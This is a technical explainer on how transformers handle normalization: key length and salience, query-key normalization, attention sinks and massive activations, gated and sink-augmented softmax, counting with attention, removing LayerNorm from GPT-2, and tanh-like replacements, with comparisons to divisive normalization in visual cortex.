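Here $q_i$ is the query of the reading token, $k_j$ is the key of a token it may read from, and $d$ is the number of components in each. The angle between the query and the key measures how well they match. The query's length multiplies all of the reading token's scores, so a longer query sharpens the whole distribution, as a larger exponent does in Heeger's model. The key's length scales that token's score for every reading token.

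| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Original weights | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Weights with the query twice as long | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Weights with B's key twice as long | 47% | 47% | 6% |

Key length is therefore a natural place to encode salience that doesn't depend on who is reading. (It raises a token only for readers whose queries point within 90 degrees of its key, and lowers it for the rest.)

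Keys can differ in length even though RMSNorm fixes the length of the vector the attention layer reads. The layer multiplies that vector by a learned matrix to produce the key, and the matrix stretches some directions more than others, so two vectors of equal length can produce keys of very different lengths. Salience therefore has to be encoded first in the direction of the residual stream vector. The key matrix then converts it into key length. Softmax, unlike RMSNorm, is sensitive to that length.

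*Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) measured key lengths while Qwen2.5-7B generated 128 tokens and found that they varied widely within each layer. *QUEST* (2026) describes how training can produce such differences. If a token's information helps reduce the loss, its key grows longer, and so does the query of the token that attends to it. But that information may be a spurious cue, in which case tokens with short keys get little attention and contribute little to further learning. QUEST therefore normalizes the keys but not the queries.

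### What happens when a model normalizes both?

Query and key lengths can grow during training until softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token, which makes training unstable. Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 prevent this with query-key normalization, which rescales each query and key. Its learned gains are the same for every token, so they can't restore the differences in length.

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, tested whether models use those differences. They ran models with 190 million parameters on 128 passages of web text. In all twelve layers, just before attention, they replaced the length of each token's key with the length of a key at the same position in another passage, but kept its direction. They did the same for queries. The table shows how much the loss rose. QK-MAP is the team's own alternative to query-key normalization.

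| Lengths shuffled | Standard attention | Query-key normalization | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole queries | 0.017 | 0.00001 | 0.006 |
| Whole keys | 0.188 | 0.00012 | 0.194 |
| Keys, separately for each head | 0.769 | 0.628 | 0.330 |

A rise of 0.188 means 21% higher perplexity, so the standard model relies on key length to predict text. Query length matters much less. Under query-key normalization, the effect almost has to be tiny, because shuffling nearly equal lengths changes very little. This result confirms that the model doesn't use whole-key length, but it doesn't show that the model has no other way to encode salience. These results come from small models trained on about two billion tokens, and the numbers may not hold for large ones.

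QK-MAP converts magnitude into a pattern. It passes the attention layer's input $x$ through pairs of waves with learned frequencies:

$$\Phi(x) = \big[\cos(xW + b),\ \sin(xW + b)\big]$$

Each cosine and its matching sine act like the hand of a clock. As $x$ grows, each hand turns at its own speed without changing length, so the length of $\Phi(x)$ stays constant. Because hands with different speeds rarely all return to the same positions at once, together they can distinguish many more magnitudes than a single hand, which repeats after each full turn. The model then computes its queries and keys from $\Phi(x)$.

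Tao and colleagues trained models of five sizes with each method, and QK-MAP had the lowest validation loss at every size.

| Parameters | Standard attention | Query-key normalization | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 370 million | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 760 million | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 1 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 7 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 |

QK-MAP's advantage over the better of the other two methods shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03 as the models grow. On eight standard tests, QK-MAP had the best average at 7 billion parameters (56.8%, against 55.9% for standard attention), but not at 190 or 760 million. In the largest models, the team hid a relevant sentence in distracting text. The contrast between attention to the sentence and to the distractors was 0.34 with QK-MAP, 0.27 with standard attention and 0.24 with query-key normalization.

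The lower loss may not come from magnitude information, because QK-MAP also adds a nonlinear step to the queries and keys, and its phases change with the direction of $x$ as well as its length. A preceding RMSNorm has also already removed most differences in the length of $x$. A version with the same nonlinear step that doesn't use the length of $x$ would be a useful control.

### Where else could salience be?

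Models with query-key normalization predict text about as well as standard ones, so they presumably carry salience in some other form. In these 190-million-parameter models, one such form is how key length is divided among heads. The normalization covers all twelve heads together, so a token can still have a long key in one head if its keys in the others are short. Shuffling lengths within each head destroys this division and raises the loss by 0.628 (last row of the shuffling table). Many models can't encode salience this way, because common implementations normalize each head separately, as *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) notes.

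A token could also encode salience in the direction of its key. Suppose all queries in a head share a component that is 0.6 times their length, which serves as a reference component. If a key has a component half its length in that shared direction, this adds 0.3 to its cosine with every query. In a head with 128 components and learned gains of one, the score is 11.3 times the cosine, so the token's score rises by 3.4 and its term in the softmax becomes 30 times as large. This leaves only slightly less room for information about content, because the rest of the key still has 87% of the key's full length.

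Models could also encode a token's importance in the length of its value vector. Query-key normalization doesn't apply to value vectors, so a token with a longer one contributes more to the output at the same attention weight.

The shuffling test can't distinguish these last two. To do so, an experimenter could swap only the keys' components along the shared query direction between tokens in one run, swap only the lengths of the values in another, and compare how much each swap raises the loss.

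### Attention sinks

The most attended token in many models shows that direction alone can be enough to mark a token as important. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported that language models give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. They called such tokens attention sinks. For *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 15-billion-parameter model as a baseline. In that model, the first token received 46.7% of all attention, averaged over the layers.

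The first token gets this attention because of the direction of its keys, not their length. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that these keys are much shorter than those of other tokens but lie at a small angle to the queries. *SinkRouter* (2026) reports the same, and also that the first token's keys form a compact cluster away from all other tokens' keys.

A sink supplies the constant that softmax lacks. Suppose a head responds to a specific feature, but the context contains only ten irrelevant tokens, which all score 0. Without a sink, they share 100% of the weight, and the head outputs a meaningless average of their value vectors. If there is also a first token that scores 5, its exponential is 148, and the ten others together get only 6% of the weight. Because the first token's value vector is also short, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.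 When a relevant token with a score of 7 appears, its exponential is 1,097 and it gets 87% of the weight. The head therefore adds little until a token matches well, much as a V1 neuron barely responds to contrasts far below its semi-saturation constant.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve a task in which the model must act only when a trigger appears. A trained one-layer model put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. An otherwise identical model that used a simple threshold function (ReLU) instead of softmax solved the task with almost no attention on the first token, because its attention weights don't have to add up to one.

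### How a huge activation produces a constant key

A useful constant should not depend on the text, but the first token could be any word. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how Llama and Qwen models produce a constant anyway. An early feedforward layer writes enormous values into a few dimensions of the first token's stream vector, and sometimes does the same for full stops and line breaks. Layers near the end of the model cancel these values by writing opposite ones. The enormous values are called massive activations, and in 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues linked them to the tokens that act as sinks.

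In between, normalization makes the token's content almost disappear, because massive activations, unlike ordinary features, are large enough to suppress nearly all of the rest of the vector. If two dimensions hold values of 1,000 and the others have a combined length of 20, the others make up only 1.4% of the normalized vector's length. The large values always have nearly the same proportions, so the attention layers receive almost the same vector and produce almost the same key whatever the token is. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first.

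*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the link in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Changing a single dimension of the first token's vector, just before the feedforward layer that creates the massive activations, could prevent them. The first token's share of attention in the next layer then fell from 0.89 to 0.46. The massive activations therefore contribute to the attention sink, but about half of it remained without them.

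### Putting a constant in the divisor

Instead of leaving the model to turn a token into a constant, a designer can add one. Evan Miller proposed in 2023 to add 1 to the softmax divisor. In the models that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes, each head learns its own constant, so that it can pay no attention to any token:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{c_i}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{c_j}}$$

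The learned number $s$ behaves like the score of an extra token with an empty value, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes. Adding this term gives softmax the form of the normalization equation, with $e^s$ as the semi-saturation constant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with such a term.

Writing $Z$ for the sum of the exponentiated scores makes the effect clearer:

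$$\frac{e^{c_i}}{e^s + Z} = \frac{e^{c_i}}{Z}\times\frac{Z}{e^s + Z}$$

The first factor is ordinary softmax. The second is the same for every token, so it leaves the relative weights unchanged and scales the head's whole output, from near 0 when nothing matches to near 1 when something matches well. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equivalence and describes the second factor as a gate. The gate restores information about the absolute quality of the match.

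Qiu and colleagues add a gate directly, multiplying each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. In the 15-billion-parameter model, this cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity also fell, from 6.03 to 5.76. The gates averaged only 0.12, so they removed most of what the heads retrieved before it reached the residual stream. When the gate was a learned constant that did not depend on the text, the first token still received 36.4% of the attention.

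Adding a constant to the divisor reduces sinks without abolishing them. *Softpick* (2025) reports a sink rate of 48% with ordinary softmax, 24% with an added 1 and 19% with a learned constant $s$. Some sinks may remain because $s$ is the same for every query, whereas the first token's score depends on the query, so the threshold it sets can vary. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests another reason. The extra term in gpt-oss has no value vector, so the model may still need the first token to add a fixed vector to the output.

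Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to separate sinks from massive activations. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are.

| Model | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Variant with query-key normalization | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
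| Gate that depends on the current token's vector | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Gate with fixed learned values | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Loss counted only after the first 1,024 tokens | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Query-key normalization almost eliminated the massive activations but left the sinks, further evidence that a sink can rely on direction alone. The last row shows the reverse, with few sinks and the largest activations. Small experiments in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also found that activations could fall by 60% without weakening the sinks. Massive activations are thus only one of the ways a model can produce a sink.

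Sinks also depend on the size of each head. When Sun and colleagues reduced each head from 128 dimensions to 8, the sink ratio fell to 4.1%, perhaps because so few dimensions leave no separate direction for the sink's key. Many of the heads that use sinks attend mostly to nearby tokens, and the drop in the table's last row suggests that sinks serve to let these heads ignore distant text.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) proposes how attention sinks and massive activations develop together. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so their error signals all pass through it during training, and these concentrated signals may produce the massive activations. In Pythia-410M, a gate that weakens each of those signals reduced the concentration of attention, the amplified error signals and the massive activations.

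### Counting identical tokens

Counting shows most clearly what a model loses without a constant. If a head attends equally to $k$ identical tokens with value $v$, each gets a weight of $1/k$, and the output is $k \times v/k = v$ for every $k$. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (2018) describes this problem in images, where attention gives the same result for one cat as for two identical cats. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves more generally that, without information about position or order, softmax attention preserves only the ratios between token counts, so a transformer can't distinguish "10" from "1100".

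Now add a sink with the same score as each token and no content. The output becomes

$$\frac{k}{k+1}\,v$$

| Identical tokens | Output without a sink | Output with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $v$ | 1/2 $v$ |
| 2 | $v$ | 2/3 $v$ |
| 4 | $v$ | 4/5 $v$ |
| 8 | $v$ | 8/9 $v$ |

This is the normalization equation with the exponent and constant both set to 1 and the count in place of contrast. It saturates in the same way, so the outputs for 1 and 2 tokens differ by 0.17, but those for 8 and 9 differ by only 0.01.

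The output's length now encodes the count, so normalizing the output alone would erase the count again. However, a pre-norm model first adds the output to the residual stream, whose other contents can act as the reference for that length.

*Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) uses the sink's share of attention, which shrinks as the count grows. If the start token has a recognizable value, the amount of that value in the output indicates the count. Without a start token, a model can use the weight of a single matching token, which is $1/k$. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) then needs a feedforward layer to turn $1/k$ back into $k$. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) avoids this inversion by working with fractions. Averaging over $i$ tokens and a start token gives the count divided by $i+1$, and the start token supplies $1/(i+1)$ for comparison. The layer-norm hash uses a similar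 idea.

### The cost of counting further

In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) worked out how large a model's weights must be to count up to $L$. They study one attention head followed by a linear readout, and round the result to the nearest whole number. If the sink's term is $\gamma$ times that of a counted token, then at a count of $k$ the output contains $k/(k+\gamma)$ of the counted token's value. A large $\gamma$ makes this fraction nearly proportional to $k$, but also brings the fractions for different counts closer together, so the readout has to magnify tiny differences. The simplest readout multiplies the fraction by $\gamma$, which gives an error of $k^2/(k+\gamma)$. For rounding to give the right count up to 100, the error must stay below one half, which requires a $\gamma$ of nearly 20,000.

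LayerNorm after the attention step makes this easier. It cancels the softmax divisor, because that divisor scales the whole vector. What remains is the direction of $A + kC$, where $A$ comes from the sink token, which has content in this model, and $C$ from one counted token. If the two are at right angles and $C$ is $\omega$ times as long as $A$, the vector's angle from $A$ is

$$\theta_k = \arctan(\omega k)$$

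An angle now encodes the count, with the sink token as the reference component. This curve stays nearly straight over a wider range because the divisor depends on the square of the count. When the counted tokens contribute a tenth as much as the sink, they increase the softmax divisor by 10% but the LayerNorm divisor by only 0.5%. Counting to 100 then requires a magnification of about 1,000 instead of 20,000.

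The weights still have to grow with $L$, so a model whose weights are just large enough for its training lengths may be unable to count in longer texts. A model that chooses among possible counts avoids this, because it only has to distinguish neighbouring counts. But it needs a separate output vector for each count, and the margins between them become tiny as $L$ grows. In trained models, the margin fell from about one thousandth when $L$ was 100 to one millionth when $L$ was 1,000.

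Experiments on small models also suggest that softmax makes counting harder. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), a standard transformer counted cells of the same colour in a grid with 25% to 32% accuracy. A version without softmax or LayerNorm reached 100% on every grid size, but because both were removed at once, we can't tell how much of the difference came from softmax.

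Large pretrained models may fail for other reasons. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The models spread their attention over the word list almost equally widely in a condition where they miscounted and in one where they didn't, and the first token was the strongest attention sink in both. Shaffy and colleagues did find some resemblance to their theory in Qwen3-4B, where the vectors for neighbouring high counts are closer together than those for neighbouring low counts.

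A fraction that saturates as the count grows can itself be useful. For an induction head, which copies from earlier matches, one match is weaker evidence than eight. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a construction in which attention to the start token acts as a few imaginary extra observations. This attention pulls the prediction away from the matches when there are few, and has less effect as they accumulate.

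## What changes when normalization is removed from a network?

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that four GPT-2 models predicted only slightly worse when each token's vector was divided by a constant instead of by its own length throughout the network. This suggests that these models don't need to divide by each vector's length. Training without normalization from the start is harder, and the versions that work replace it with a function that limits each component of the vector separately.

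### A fixed divisor in GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in LayerNorm's formula with a single number $\bar{s}$, its average over many tokens:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i \;\rightarrow\; g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\bar{s}} + b_i$$

Replacing layer normalization's standard deviation with a fixed divisor makes the step linear, so it preserves differences in length. After subtracting the mean, dividing by 10 turns (30, 10) into (1, −1) and (60, 20) into (2, −2). Layer normalization would turn both into (1, −1).

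Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the models, so the LayerNorms were replaced one at a time while training continued on web text, starting with those in the feedforward layers and ending with the one before the logits. In GPT-2 XL, one of 145 normalization steps was replaced every four to six training updates. The loss usually jumped after a replacement and then recovered.

The table gives the loss on texts from the Pile, a large public collection. The team left out texts with tokens that never occur in the web text used for the extra training.

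| Model | Original | Extra training, with LayerNorm | Extra training, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raised XL's loss by about 0.03 compared with the original model, and about a third of that increase came from the extra training itself. Training for longer did not close the gap between the last two columns, so LayerNorm seems to bring a small but lasting benefit.

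*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an even smaller degradation, 0.009, in a GPT-2-sized model that uses a variant of softmax. But that model processed another 1.3 billion tokens during the removal, which may have hidden part of the damage.

### Enormous losses on three texts

On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of XL without LayerNorm was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). Three of the 10,000 texts caused the high average. In each, the problem began at a form feed, tab or line break that followed another line break, a combination missing from the extra training text. Some later tokens in these texts had losses in the millions.

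LayerNorm prevents losses that large because it fixes the length of the final vector before the learned gains are applied, which limits the size of every logit. With a fixed divisor instead, an unfamiliar input can produce a very long vector and therefore extreme logits.

Ordinary training also tends to lengthen vectors once nothing fixes their scale. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) explain why in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and the correct one's logit is higher by 5. Doubling the final vector doubles the gap to 10 and cuts the loss from 0.007 to 0.00005, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. If the other token is correct, doubling the vector raises the loss from 5 to 10. With normalization, doubling the vector changes neither loss. Kanavalau and colleagues could remove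 the final normalization too if they added a penalty that kept the vector's scale near a fixed target.

### Attribution and entropy neurons

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component, such as an attention head, adds to the correct token's logit. The estimate holds the final LayerNorm's divisor fixed, but deleting the head's output changes that divisor. In GPT-2 Small, the average gap between the estimate and the actual effect of deletion was 49% of the average effect, and removing LayerNorm reduced the gap to zero.

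The zero follows from the algebra, since a fixed divisor does not change after a deletion. The 49% is more informative because it measures how much a shared divisor distorts a common research method. Predictions may change by much less, since one token's lead over another may stay almost intact, as in the self-repair example.

Removing LayerNorm also disabled the entropy neurons, which lower the model's confidence by enlarging the divisor in the final LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removal. Fixing all three at their average activations lowered the original model's entropy by more than 3% and changed its loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, fixing them changed neither. The neurons kept their characteristic output vectors, but the length they added to the residual stream no longer shrank the logits.

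GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from 0.019 to 0.034. The disabled neurons are probably not the whole cause. When the team held these neurons fixed in a GPT-2 Small that had kept LayerNorm through the extra training, its entropy fell to that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by 0.06.

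### Why the lengths became uniform

The training procedure made the vectors nearly equal in length, so the success of a fixed divisor is not evidence that models do not need the information in a vector's length, or that they can use it once normalization is removed.

Large differences in length made training unstable, so the team added an auxiliary loss, a penalty on those differences:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \times \text{average of } (s_t - \hat{s})^2$$

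Here $s_t$ is the standard deviation of token $t$'s vector just before the logits, $\hat{s}$ is its average over ordinary tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If every $s_t$ equalled $\hat{s}$, dividing by $\hat{s}$ would give exactly the same result as the last LayerNorm. The penalty therefore pushes the model toward a state where removing that LayerNorm changes nothing.

The change was largest for the first token. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of its vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. With LayerNorm removed, the length stays between about 300 and 500 throughout the model.

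Lengths also evened out in runs without the penalty. One explanation is that the layers had learned to work with inputs of one fixed size, and making the lengths similar is the quickest way to restore such inputs within a few hundred updates. This is simpler than the other possibility, that differences in length were of little use. If length had carried useful information, the model could also have moved it into direction during those updates. A better test would train for longer without the penalty, use a fixed target only for the average length, and check whether length begins to track something like the intensity of a review.

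Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeeDNorm*, instead gave the information back to a model that still normalizes. Their version of RMSNorm adjusts the gains for each token:

$$z_i = \big[g_i + a_i\tanh(w\cdot x)\big]\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)}$$

The learned vector $w$ picks out one direction. Doubling $x$ doubles $w\cdot x$, so the output again depends on the length of $x$. Language models trained faster and scored better with this step than with RMSNorm. But $w\cdot x$ also depends on the direction of $x$, and the step adds a nonlinear operation. A control that computed $w\cdot x$ from the normalized vector would show whether length itself helped.

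### A squashing curve for each component

*Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots the inputs of LayerNorm against its outputs in trained image and speech models. For each token, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is one divided by that token's standard deviation. Extreme values occur mostly in tokens with a large standard deviation, whose lines are shallow, so in deeper layers the combined points from all tokens form an S-shaped curve.

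The researchers replaced normalization with such a curve, called Dynamic Tanh:

$$z_i = g_i\tanh(\alpha x_i) + b_i$$

The function tanh is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Each layer learns one value of $\alpha$, which sets how soon the curve flattens, and uses it for every token. Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens with tanh in place of RMSNorm, had final losses within 0.01 of those of otherwise identical models with RMSNorm.

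In 2026, Chen, Lu and colleagues, in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better curve. The best candidates were centred on zero, bounded, responsive to small inputs, and always rising or always falling. Their choice, Derf, uses the error function, the running total of a bell curve rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

$$z_i = g_i\,\text{erf}(\alpha x_i + s) + b_i$$

Derf's shift $s$ is also learned. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, Derf matched LayerNorm's validation loss of 2.94, while Dynamic Tanh reached 2.97. On the training text, Derf's loss was slightly higher than LayerNorm's (2.97 against 2.95). Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed curve fits the training data less closely because it cannot adapt to each token, and that this helps it generalize.

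### Saturation without suppression

Zhu and colleagues compare their curve to the saturation of biological neurons. The curve is closer to the explanation of saturation that Heeger's model replaced, in which each neuron approaches its own maximum firing rate. With a fixed curve, a neuron's relative preferences would weaken at high contrast, which doesn't happen in V1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, drives of 0.4 and 0.2 produce outputs in a ratio of almost two to one, but drives of 4 and 2 produce 0.96 and 0.76, a ratio of about 1.3 to one. Normalization divides both drives by the same number, so the ratio stays at two to one.

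The next table compares the two operations on a vector with a feature, a reference component and another feature, each in its own coordinate.

| Feature, reference, other | Feature after dividing by length | Feature after $\tanh(0.5x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Divisive normalization and Dynamic Tanh both saturate as a feature grows, so a compressed response to intensity is not evidence that a network divides by pooled activity. Only division cancels a doubling of the whole vector and lets a strong feature in one coordinate suppress the others. A model with Dynamic Tanh can therefore register intensity without a large, steady reference component in the residual stream. If such models still kept one, it would probably serve some other purpose.

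The separation is less clean when features share coordinates, as they usually do in language models. For example, a feature that adds 0.5 to a coordinate produces an output of 0.24 on its own, but if another feature has already raised the coordinate to 4, the same 0.5 adds only 0.01 to the output. This suppression affects only features that use the same coordinates.

Attention sinks separate the effects of a transformer's two divisors, the one in softmax and the one in LayerNorm or RMSNorm. If sinks exist because softmax must distribute all its weight, they should survive the removal of normalization, and they do. Sun and colleagues found that Dynamic Tanh prevented massive activations, but the first token still served as a sink. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Dynamic Tanh reduced the size of activations and the concentration of attention in a one-billion-parameter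 Llama model, but attention was still concentrated. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%. Normalization therefore contributes to sinks but is not necessary for them.

### Normalization as an aid to training

A linear step can replace LayerNorm in a trained GPT-2, but it fails when used from the start of training. When Zhu and colleagues trained an image transformer with $\alpha x_i$ in place of $\tanh(\alpha x_i)$, it reached 61% accuracy before training broke down, compared with 82.5% for tanh. The two experiments used different kinds of data, but together they suggest that much of normalization's benefit comes during training.

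Removing normalization changes how quickly error signals grow as they pass back through the layers. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) derives this growth for untrained networks. The residual stream vector gets longer with depth, and LayerNorm's division makes each later layer less sensitive to changes in it. When a tanh-like curve replaces LayerNorm, sensitivity falls more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that layer $b$ amplifies the signal by $1 + 0.5/b$ with LayerNorm and by $1 + 0.5/\sqrt{b}$ with tanh. Over 100 layers, the signal grows about 11-fold with LayerNorm and about 6,000-fold with tanh.

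This fits reports that Dynamic Tanh is fragile in deep models. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by bounding the inputs according to the data, which restores some of the adaptation that Dynamic Tanh removed.

The effect of removing normalization also depends on the amount of training data. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained 64-million-parameter models with Dynamic Tanh in place of LayerNorm. This lowered validation loss by 27% with one million tokens of text, when the ordinary model was memorizing, but raised it by 19% with 118 million. In the first case, 49% of inputs fell on the flat parts of the tanh curve, compared with 23% in the second, so the curve seems to help by limiting what a model can memorize. Verma's training runs were short, and a larger starting value of $\alpha$ made the increase in loss smaller.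 Zhu and colleagues tuned that value for each Llama model, which may be one reason they found no comparable increase.

### Do brains and transformers normalize for the same reason?

In the networks that Eyono and colleagues trained, layer normalization helped learning through its effect on error signals, not on activity. It changes an error signal $\delta_i$ in three ways:

$$\hat{\delta}_i = \frac{1}{s}\left(\delta_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \delta_j - \frac{z_i}{n}\sum_j \delta_j z_j\right)$$

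The factor $1/s$ rescales the errors, the first sum centres them by subtracting their mean, and the last term removes the part that matches the pattern of normalized activity $z$. Centring was the part that mattered in their networks. It turns errors of 3, 1 and 2 into 1, −1 and 0, so it can reverse the direction in which a connection changes.

A simple circuit could centre errors. Eyono and colleagues prove that one inhibitory unit with fixed, random positive weights approximates the mean when it pools many signals. A network with such a unit learned equally well. But they assume that neurons receive suitable error signals, and they present the circuit as a hypothesis about the algorithm rather than about actual neurons.

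The task also favoured centring because it changed brightness by adding the same amount to every pixel, and subtracting a mean removes that kind of change. Rescaling might matter more if contrast varied, since contrast multiplies the differences between pixels.

Centring is unlikely to explain why normalization helps language models. With RMSNorm, the error signals lack the centring term, yet Verma found that models with RMSNorm and LayerNorm differed in loss by at most 0.7%. Transformers probably benefit more from control over the scale of their activity and error signals.

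The brain has reason to keep normalizing even after learning, because the contrast of a scene can change from one glance to the next. Efficient coding explains why neurons should not all encode that contrast. A transformer looks up the same starting vector for a word every time, so its input has no equivalent of changing contrast. The vector lengths it normalizes come mostly from its own layers, and a few hundred training updates can make them nearly uniform. Cortex might also normalize error signals to help learning, but Eyono and colleagues show only that this would work in a small artificial network.
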